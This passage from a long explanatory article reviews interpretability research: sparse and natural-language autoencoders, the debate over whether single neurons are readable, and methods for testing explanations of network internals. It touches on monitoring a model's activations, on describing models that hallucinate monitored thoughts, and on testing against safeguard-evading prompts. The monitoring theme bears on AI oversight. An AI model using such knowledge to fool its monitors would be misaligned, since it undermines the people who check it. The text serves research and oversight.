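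Goodfire has also revised what it expects SAEs to find. Researchers first hoped that each direction would represent one concept, with the activation showing how strongly that concept was present. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry?* argues that straight lines are not the basic units of every representation, but that SAE features can still help researchers find more complicated shapes.

### Describing activations in plain language

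By 2026 researchers were still using SAEs, as in the Barclays monitor, but they also had newer tools, such as the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6.

These work like an SAE, but use an English description instead of a list of features. If the activations rebuilt from the description are close to the originals, the description must have contained much of their information. Analysts don't have to label millions of features, and a sentence can express how several concepts relate, which a list of labels can't.

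But a description can be partly false and still produce a good reconstruction. Suppose it reads, "An annoyed customer is asking about mortgage rates." If the part about mortgage rates is enough to rebuild most of the activations, training will do little to correct a mistake about the customer's mood. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the describing model can hallucinate the thoughts an operator wants to monitor. It adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description. Researchers can at least ablate an SAE feature on its own, but these descriptions come from another large network that is itself hard to explain.

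Operators therefore need independent checks on the descriptions, like those Anthropic made for Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap returned to single neurons, arguing that researchers had abandoned them too early.

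## Whether single neurons can be read

An analyst who could read neurons directly wouldn't need an SAE. Neurons are part of the network itself, so reading them avoids the information lost in an SAE's approximate copy, and the bank's log already contains their activations. Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish that view of neurons, published an essay arguing that it was mistaken.

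Futurism's *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the nearly 26,000-word essay and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Several researchers outside Goodfire were less impressed. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what it means to call a neuron readable.

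### What a gated neuron computes

A neuron in the kiosk network computes one weighted sum and applies ReLU to it. Many current language models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums from the same incoming numbers, x. One sum uses a list of gate weights, g, and the other a list of "up" weights, u:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. With invented sums, the neuron behaves like this:

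| Gate sum | After SiLU | Up sum | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −2 | 0.28 |

When the gate sum is 3, the gate is open and the neuron responds strongly, but at −3 the gate is nearly closed. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, but a gated neuron can respond strongly with either sign. Researchers call the two signs its poles.

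The neuron's activation multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, and the result is added to the layer's output. A positive activation therefore adds a multiple of w, and a negative one adds a multiple of −w. If w makes the model more likely to output "yes", a negative activation makes it less likely to. Analysts have to interpret these two cases, called the neuron's poles, separately, so a network with a million neurons has two million poles to explain.

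The gate and up weights determine what makes the neuron fire, while w determines what it adds. These can give quite different impressions of the same neuron. Shone and Dunlap describe one in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on both a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by what makes it fire, but in both cases it adds "John". Its activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so it adds "John" by adding −w. An analyst who got the sign wrong would conclude that the neuron steers the model away from "John".

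### Earlier work at Transluce

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the lab Transluce released English descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, along with the model that writes them. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. The describing model has only eight billion parameters, so producing the descriptions takes little compute.

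The descriptions cover what makes a neuron fire. The description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John, so an auditor searching the descriptions for that name would miss the neuron.

In another Transluce project, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues tested whether neurons can serve as the parts of a circuit. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. On questions like the one about Dallas, they found small sets of neurons that carry out a single step, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by adjusting them. They concluded that neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs", so an analyst can work with a similarly small number of parts without training an SAE first.

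This is strong evidence that neurons are useful units, because the researchers intervened on them and saw the behaviour change. It doesn't establish Cammarata's claim, made nearly a year later, that a person can say what each of the 100 neurons does.

### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returned to Inception v1, the image network with a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

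Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in the same network in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread across several unrelated dog neurons. They took this as superposition, as in the example with Korean text, citations and web requests. They thought the network stored the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination of dog neurons, so the network wasn't storing it there. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

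If this is right, the original example of superposition is no longer evidence for it. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation for neurons that respond to several things. Ruling it out doesn't make the neurons easier to read. Suppose a network represents two features with two neurons, using the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Yet each feature changes the activation of both neurons, so an analyst looking at one neuron can't tell which feature is present.

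### Retraining the old network

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining Inception v1 with architectural improvements that developers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, while keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he found that 99–100% were in the retrained version.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them readable at every size. If networks use the same neuron for unrelated things when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the most confusing. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many specific kinds of car.

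This suggests that the confusing neurons in the original's last layer resulted from a flaw in its design rather than being an unavoidable result of having too few neurons. It is weaker evidence that networks are already clean, since this one became clean only after Cammarata changed it. When he retrained the original design, the deep layers were still messy, although the least readable neurons he could find responded to closely related things.

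*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Explanations based on its neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. This fits Cammarata's explanation, that older designs are to blame, but it means that analysts have to check each network before relying on its neurons.

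### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to a pattern he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it takes on related roles, much as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron developed in three steps:

1. It detected the letters "iy".
2. It grew to detect "diy".
3. It grew to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all.

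Checkpoints from training show the step that connects "iy" and "do it yourself", two triggers that might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron. Tracking a network's parameters seldom explains much on its own, but here it helps explain what a finished neuron does.

It also helps guard against wishful thinking. People can connect almost any two things if they look long enough, and an analyst who hopes to find clean neurons will be tempted to accept a weak connection. If the checkpoints show the neuron responding to "diy" before "do it yourself", the analyst didn't just make up the connection afterwards.

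### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Neuron poles | Estimated share |
| --- | --- |
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023 an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He credits better tools and more modern models for the difference. But the two figures come from different models and criteria, so they don't show that neurons have become 50 times more readable.

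The estimate also depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations the analyst includes. One neuron in the essay responds most strongly to texts about the Titanic, and weakly to texts about other voyages and steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 for the Titanic, 3 for other voyages and 1 for steam engines. An analyst who ignores activations below half the maximum will count one subject, and lowering that cutoff to 5% of the maximum raises the count to three.

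Mistakes by the tools can push the estimate the other way. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the tool used only the preceding text, and the next word was "boat". When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons did not respond to arbitrary mixtures of things.

He warns readers not to treat these percentages as precise, and says he kept a rough figure in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one. He also calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The people who made the estimate already believed the hypothesis, and their employer develops interpretability tools, so the estimate needs independent checks.

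### Can a description predict what a neuron does?

Goodfire published a technical companion in November, with Cammarata among its authors. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like GPT-OSS, this model has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, in each layer, and a part of the network called the router chooses a few of them for each token. The Qwen model also has a shared expert that is always on.

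The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. They left the shared expert unchanged, and the loss rose by 2.9%.

If the loss had been 2.00, this would raise it to 2.058 and lower the probability that the model typically gives the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The rise is small given how much was removed, but, as with OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, a small rise in loss can cancel a lot of training. If doubling the training compute lowers a model's loss by 3%, this rise cancels almost a full doubling.

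Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons cause each neuron to fire and which later ones use its output. They grouped the results into modes, each a distinct role the neuron plays in the network. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes.

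AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. To test the descriptions, the researchers gave them to a separate model and set it three tasks:

- Detection: the model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was random text, which is an easy standard, and accuracy of this kind means less for a neuron that seldom fires.
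- Simulation: it predicted the neuron's activation token by token, for strong activations. These predictions recovered 73% of the damage caused by ablating the neuron, measured against the most that was possible to recover.
- Writing: it wrote texts that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

To illustrate the simulation score, suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss on certain texts from 2.00 to 2.10, and the best possible simulation would bring it back to 2.02. A simulation can then recover at most 0.08. Recovering 73% of this would lower the loss by 0.058, to about 2.04.

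The writing test is the most persuasive, because a story an analyst made up about a neuron after the fact would be unlikely to produce texts that set a new record. Together, the tests show that descriptions can capture a good deal about a neuron's strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is in the top or bottom 3%, and that the team's descriptions became less precise as activations got weaker.

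The results could still be worse on unusual inputs. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but wanted to know which texts Goodfire had used, because the purpose of interpretability is to explain behaviour in situations that nobody expected. The post suggests testing the methods on:

- strings of random words
- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
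- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts
- prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it tells people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt. A neuron description that only repeats a customer's question about mortgages would be accurate but useless to the bank.

### What neurons add to the output

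Instead of looking mainly at what makes neurons fire, Shone and Dunlap studied what they contribute to the model's output. To interpret a neuron's fixed list w, they used the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For any layer, the lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text:

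1. Researchers run the model on 1,000 prompts. They use calculus to find how a small change in the list at that layer would change the list at the last layer, for the same token and every later one.
2. They average the results into a single matrix, J. The average keeps the effects that are common to many contexts and plays down those that are specific to one.
3. They multiply the activations they want to read by J, rescale the result and apply the model's final matrix, which gives a score for every token.
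4. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

Suppose each list contains only two numbers. J doubles the first and halves the second, and the final matrix uses the first number as the score for "John" and the second as the score for "bank". If a neuron has w = (−1, 0.2), its negative pole adds −w = (1, −0.2), which J turns into (2, −0.1). If we ignore the rescaling, "John" scores 2 and "bank" scores −0.1, so the neuron's negative pole makes the model more likely to output "John".

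Shone and Dunlap wanted to answer three objections that had led researchers to give up on reading single neurons, one of which was that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can therefore fire on varied inputs and still make a coherent contribution, as with "John".

When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This counts against another objection, that the network represents the same concept differently in each layer, so analysts would have to learn each one's code separately.

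The remaining objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. They partly agreed, because they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an analyst could still follow how the model recalled it.

The 1% figure is only as reliable as the lens. The basic J-lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. If a neuron's second contribution has no one-word name, the lens could miss it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text distort the average the lens uses. Their improved version sorts similar activations into groups, fits a matrix to each group and gives little weight to groups with poor readings.

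There is also some evidence that the same direction doesn't always have the same meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single list of numbers that steered a language model towards four tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two other lists each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one.

This matters for neurons because a neuron adds the same list at different strengths. In principle, it could push the model towards one thing at an activation of 2 and another at an activation of 6. Hewitt trained the lists to have these effects, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary neurons behave this way. Still, analysts should test a neuron's effect at several strengths before giving it one label.

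### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token when the loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%.

Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they have no experts and use all their neurons for every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. But the larger models also had many more neurons, so the number they needed went up. The figures for Google's Gemma 3 show both trends:

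| Gemma 3 model | Neurons in total | Share needed | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 270 million parameters | about 37,000 | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| 27 billion parameters | about 1.33 million | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

The number also rose about sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite. An analyst who spent one second on each neuron would need almost four hours to look at the neurons behind a single token in the smallest Gemma 3 model, and 79 hours in the largest.

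This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain everything a large model does, but less so for an operator who wants to explain one behaviour. The 286,000 neurons are needed to keep the model's predictions in general almost unchanged, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 to control subject-verb agreement.

The study also shows that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, which kept all of its neurons in Goodfire's test. With those neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If the neurons to keep are instead chosen from a single pool that includes the shared expert's, the model needs 12% to stay within the same loss.

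Experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron that receives only numerals can't respond to anything else, so it will look selective even if its weights aren't very selective. In two models with experts, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, made the neurons look almost as selective, which means that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting.

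inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the result may be different there. Nor has the study tested Cammarata's 90% figure, because it counted neurons without labelling them. A labelling study is planned.

### Disagreements about facts and about "readable"

According to *Media Monitor*, Stanford researcher Chris Potts said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. His criticism was a reasonable response to the preliminary audit, but he made it in October, before Goodfire published the experiments with neuron descriptions.

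Nanda called the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reported that Nanda thinks the claim stretches "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

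Some of these disputes are about facts that further experiments could settle. Other researchers can retrain Inception v1 and look for a neuron that detects cars from the activity of the dog neurons. They can also have independent raters label a random sample of Qwen3-32B's poles, and test Goodfire's descriptions on the unusual texts that testingthewaters listed.

Researchers could also agree on the results and still disagree about whether a neuron that responds to both Colorado and tornadoes has one job or two, since the words share an ending and Colorado has tornadoes. Cammarata raises the same problem with closely related idioms in two languages. Tigges and colleagues accept that calling a neuron monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept, so they classify neurons by their role in the network instead.

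The Gemma 3 results can likewise support either side. The largest model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest model does, but an analyst would have to examine about 20 times as many neurons.

Goodfire has good evidence that many neurons are readable in the sense that a short description predicts when they fire strongly. Premise 4 requires more because it is about the whole model's answers, and even a description of every neuron would leave out the attention heads. Cammarata acknowledges that some people have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

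## How to test an explanation of a network's internals

After labelling a neuron or drawing a circuit, an analyst still has to check whether the explanation is right. A convincing explanation may be wrong, and some tools produce convincing explanations even of networks that have learned nothing.

### Four properties of an explanation

Suppose the bank has a small network that raises an alarm about suspicious transfers. Neurons A and B both switch on when a transfer comes from abroad, and the alarm goes off if either is on. Neuron C switches on for large transfers, but nothing later in the network uses it. When a large transfer from abroad sets off the alarm, analysts can judge an explanation by four standards:

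- Plausible: it convinces people.
- Faithful: it describes the computation the network in fact performs.
- Complete: it includes everything the network uses for this behaviour.
- Minimal: it includes nothing unnecessary.

The explanation "The amount was large" is plausible, since criminals move large sums, but it isn't faithful, because the alarm doesn't depend on C. "Neuron A detected a foreign transfer" is faithful but incomplete, because B would have set off the alarm without A. A circuit of A, B and C is complete but not minimal, because it doesn't need C.

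*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the first two standards, and suggests that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst kind. For example, a customer appealing against a blocked transfer could dispute a reason that played no part in the decision.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers measure three of these standards for circuits. For faithfulness, they run the circuit without the rest of the network and compare its output with the full network's. For minimality, they remove parts of the circuit and see whether its behaviour changes. For completeness, they remove the same parts from the circuit and the full network, and check whether the two still behave alike. A circuit containing only neuron A passes the first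 two tests but fails the third, because the full network still raises the alarm when A is removed and the circuit does not.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied these measures to a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The paper uses this circuit to explain how the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The measurements supported the explanation but also revealed gaps in it.

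### Predicting when a neuron fires

When researchers test a label by using it to predict a neuron's firing, the result depends on how they score the predictions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron for pets that is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Share of firings that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that make the neuron fire | Overlap |
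| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. Many researchers show people only the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits. This measures the first column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scoring methods give a correct label a lower score after it is made too narrow or too broad. Only five did so reliably.

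Neurons that seldom fire cause a further problem. Suppose an analyst tests a description on equal numbers of passages where the neuron fires and where it doesn't, and the predictions are 95% accurate. Assume that both kinds of error are equally common, so the description misses 5% of firings and gives a false alarm on 5% of the other passages. If the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 of ordinary text, then in 100,000 passages:

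- The neuron fires in 100, and the description correctly predicts 95 of these firings.
- It doesn't fire in the other 99,900, but the description predicts a firing in 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 predicted firings are real, or about 2%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the two error rates are equal. A description that missed 10% of firings but never gave a false alarm would also score 95% on the balanced test, and every firing it predicted would be real. Readers therefore can't infer much about performance on ordinary text from Goodfire's 95% detection figure unless they also know both error rates and how often the neurons fire.

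Even a label that predicts a neuron's firing perfectly doesn't prove that the network uses the neuron, as neuron C shows. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about refusals. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, the layer contains information about the refusal, but an earlier layer may have caused both the activations and the refusal. To find out whether the layer affects refusals, researchers have to change its activations.

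### Switching parts off

Ablating neuron C leaves the alarm unchanged, which correctly suggests that the alarm doesn't need C. But ablating A also changes nothing, because B still works, so the lack of an effect doesn't show that a part is idle. Researchers have found similar backups in language models, where some attention heads take over when others are switched off.

The size of an ablation's effect depends on what replaces the activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but the neuron may never have an activation near zero in normal use. Researchers can instead use the neuron's average activation, or its activation on another input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these two choices remove only what varies between inputs and keep what is constant. The seven earlier studies they reviewed all used different procedures,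 and small changes in procedure often changed a circuit's faithfulness score substantially.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) shows that setting neurons to zero can be misleading. Yavuz had a small Qwen model choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the preference, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Zeroing them had removed a constant that later layers relied on, much like deleting a bias from the kiosk network, so the 27% drop is not good evidence that the neurons hold knowledge about capitals.

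A circuit can also pass some tests and fail others. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) sets three strict tests. The circuit should do the task as well as the full model, the model should be unable to do the task without the circuit, and the circuit should have no unnecessary connections.

| Circuit | Strict tests passed |
| --- | --- |
| Two circuits that people had built into models by hand | 3 of 3 each |
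| Induction, which completes repeated text | 2 of 3 |
| Completing descriptions in program code | 1 of 3 |
| The "John and Mary" circuit | 0 of 3 |
| Choosing a later year | 0 of 3 |

The four circuits researchers had discovered in trained models were still far from random collections of parts, but they are better seen as approximations. Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the connections in two of them with little loss.

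### Swapping activations between two runs

Researchers can also run the network on two inputs and copy part of its activity from one run into the other. Suppose a transfer is domestic, so A and B are both off. If researchers copy in A's activation from a foreign transfer, the network raises the alarm. This shows that A can trigger the alarm alone, which ablating A couldn't reveal. A swap can also test what a part represents. When Anthropic replaced a model's Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

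In an experiment from Cammarata's essay on readable neurons, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. With a group of 18 neurons removed, it answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 24%. Removing 18 random neurons left that probability at 91%. Removing random neurons is a proper control, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the 18 neurons in the original group mattered or what information they carried.

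Yavuz studied similar two-step questions in three smaller models. One question requires the model to get from The Lion King to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz took the activations of 12 neurons from a run where the model had to answer only the first step, and copied them into a run on the full question. In 26 of 32 cases, the model then began its answer with the result of the first step. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

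Yavuz also copied in activations from unrelated two-step questions, and these greatly weakened the correct answer too. Part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the calculation rather than from supplying information about Simba. Without this control, an analyst would have concluded that the neurons held more specific information than the evidence supports.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

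In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. A scan measures thousands of places, so some will match by chance. If researchers test 10,000 places and accept a 5% risk of error at each, they should expect about 500 false discoveries. Stricter thresholds that account for the number of tests make these false discoveries disappear.

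Interpretability researchers can use a network with random weights as a control. It has the same design as the trained network but hasn't learned anything. If a method explains both networks equally well, its results don't depend on what the trained network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image, by replacing an image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps throughout. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained network. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed with the weights.

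The result of the test depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures: its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked visibly different for a network with random weights. So a method that fails on one set of images may pass on another. Passing shows only that the maps depend on the network's weights, and such maps can still be wrong.

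Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, carried out the equivalent test for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as a few active features:

1. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made versions with random weights.
2. They trained separate SAEs on the activations of the trained and random versions, using 100 million tokens of text.
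3. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge which marked tokens made the feature active.
4. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's usual list, so that a word never had the same representation twice.

Labels for the control did little better than guessing. But in many settings, especially in the larger models, labels for the random versions scored about as well as labels for the trained ones.

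Random layers scramble the numbers for a word in a consistent way, so an SAE can still find a feature for a word such as "file". Features that respond to one word are the easiest to label. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models were mostly active on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the label scores did not reflect this difference.

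Commenters on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepted the result but explained much of it this way. They also pointed out that Anthropic had trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023. That SAE found many single-word features, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. The result from Heap and colleagues is strong evidence against relying on average label scores, but much weaker evidence against SAEs. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

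More recent work suggests that the problem is wider. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four sparse autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. All four recovered mainly the most common features.

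Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAE's own weights at or near random values:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Ordinary SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random SAEs still had other, trainable weights, and the language models had learned a lot that an SAE could find. But if fixing the directions or triggers of features nearly at random lowers scores so little, a high score can't establish that an SAE has found the right directions or triggers.

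### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if an explanation beats every random baseline, other explanations may fit the evidence equally well. The explanation is then not identifiable, even with the network's weights fixed.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR with different algorithms, such as "one or the other, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

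The researchers found 85 circuits in this one network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which gave more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose activity matched the steps, even after their activity was swapped. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons.

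In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. A language model uses its neurons for many tasks, so there is reason to hope that it leaves less room for rival explanations than a toy network does. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at larger scale needs to show why.

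Yavuz's experiment offers some evidence from three real language models. For each question, Yavuz tested all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons. In the Qwen model, swapping four of the 12 was enough to change the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Across the three models, swapping all 12 changed the preferred answer on 28 questions. On 17 of these, there were two groups with no neuron in common, and swapping either group was enough to change the answer. An analyst who found only one of the groups might have reported it as the mechanism. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

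Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions, so engineers can use either. Rival circuits are similarly harmless if they make the same predictions about everything the operator cares about. But a circuit with only neuron A and one with only neuron B predict different results from repairing or removing A. An operator who switched off A to stop false alarms would still get them.

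### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) responds to these problems by proposing that an explanation be treated like a statistical parameter estimated from data. When the bank estimates that the coefficient for late payments is 0.7, it can report a margin of error and test the rival hypothesis that late payments make no difference. Analysts would do the same for a circuit or a label.

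Analysts first choose the questions an explanation must answer, the explanations they will consider, and a measure of error, D. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation is the one with the lowest error, and it is identifiable if no other explanation has an error as low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network like the bank's alarm. Suppose half of all ordinary transfers come from abroad, and the analyst also asks what happens when someone forces A or B on during a domestic transfer. The alarm actually goes off in both cases.

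| Circuit | Error on ordinary transfers | Error with A forced on | Error with B forced on | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither neuron | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits fit the ordinary transfers equally well, and a million more such transfers wouldn't separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. The forced activations do separate them. In this network it is obvious which neurons to force, but in a large one nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations. When several explanations still fit, the proposal is to report all of them, not just the one the method happened to find.

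Analysts should also apply their method to random networks and count how many do at least as well as the trained one. If k out of B random networks do, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If seven of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result could easily be due to chance.

Méloux and coauthors tried this on BERT, using probes to predict from each layer whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than random guessing on every layer, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on 100 random versions of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers did better than on the random versions. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already in the words and survives a pass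 through random layers. The comparison separates what the trained network adds from what was already in its input.

### Objections and later work

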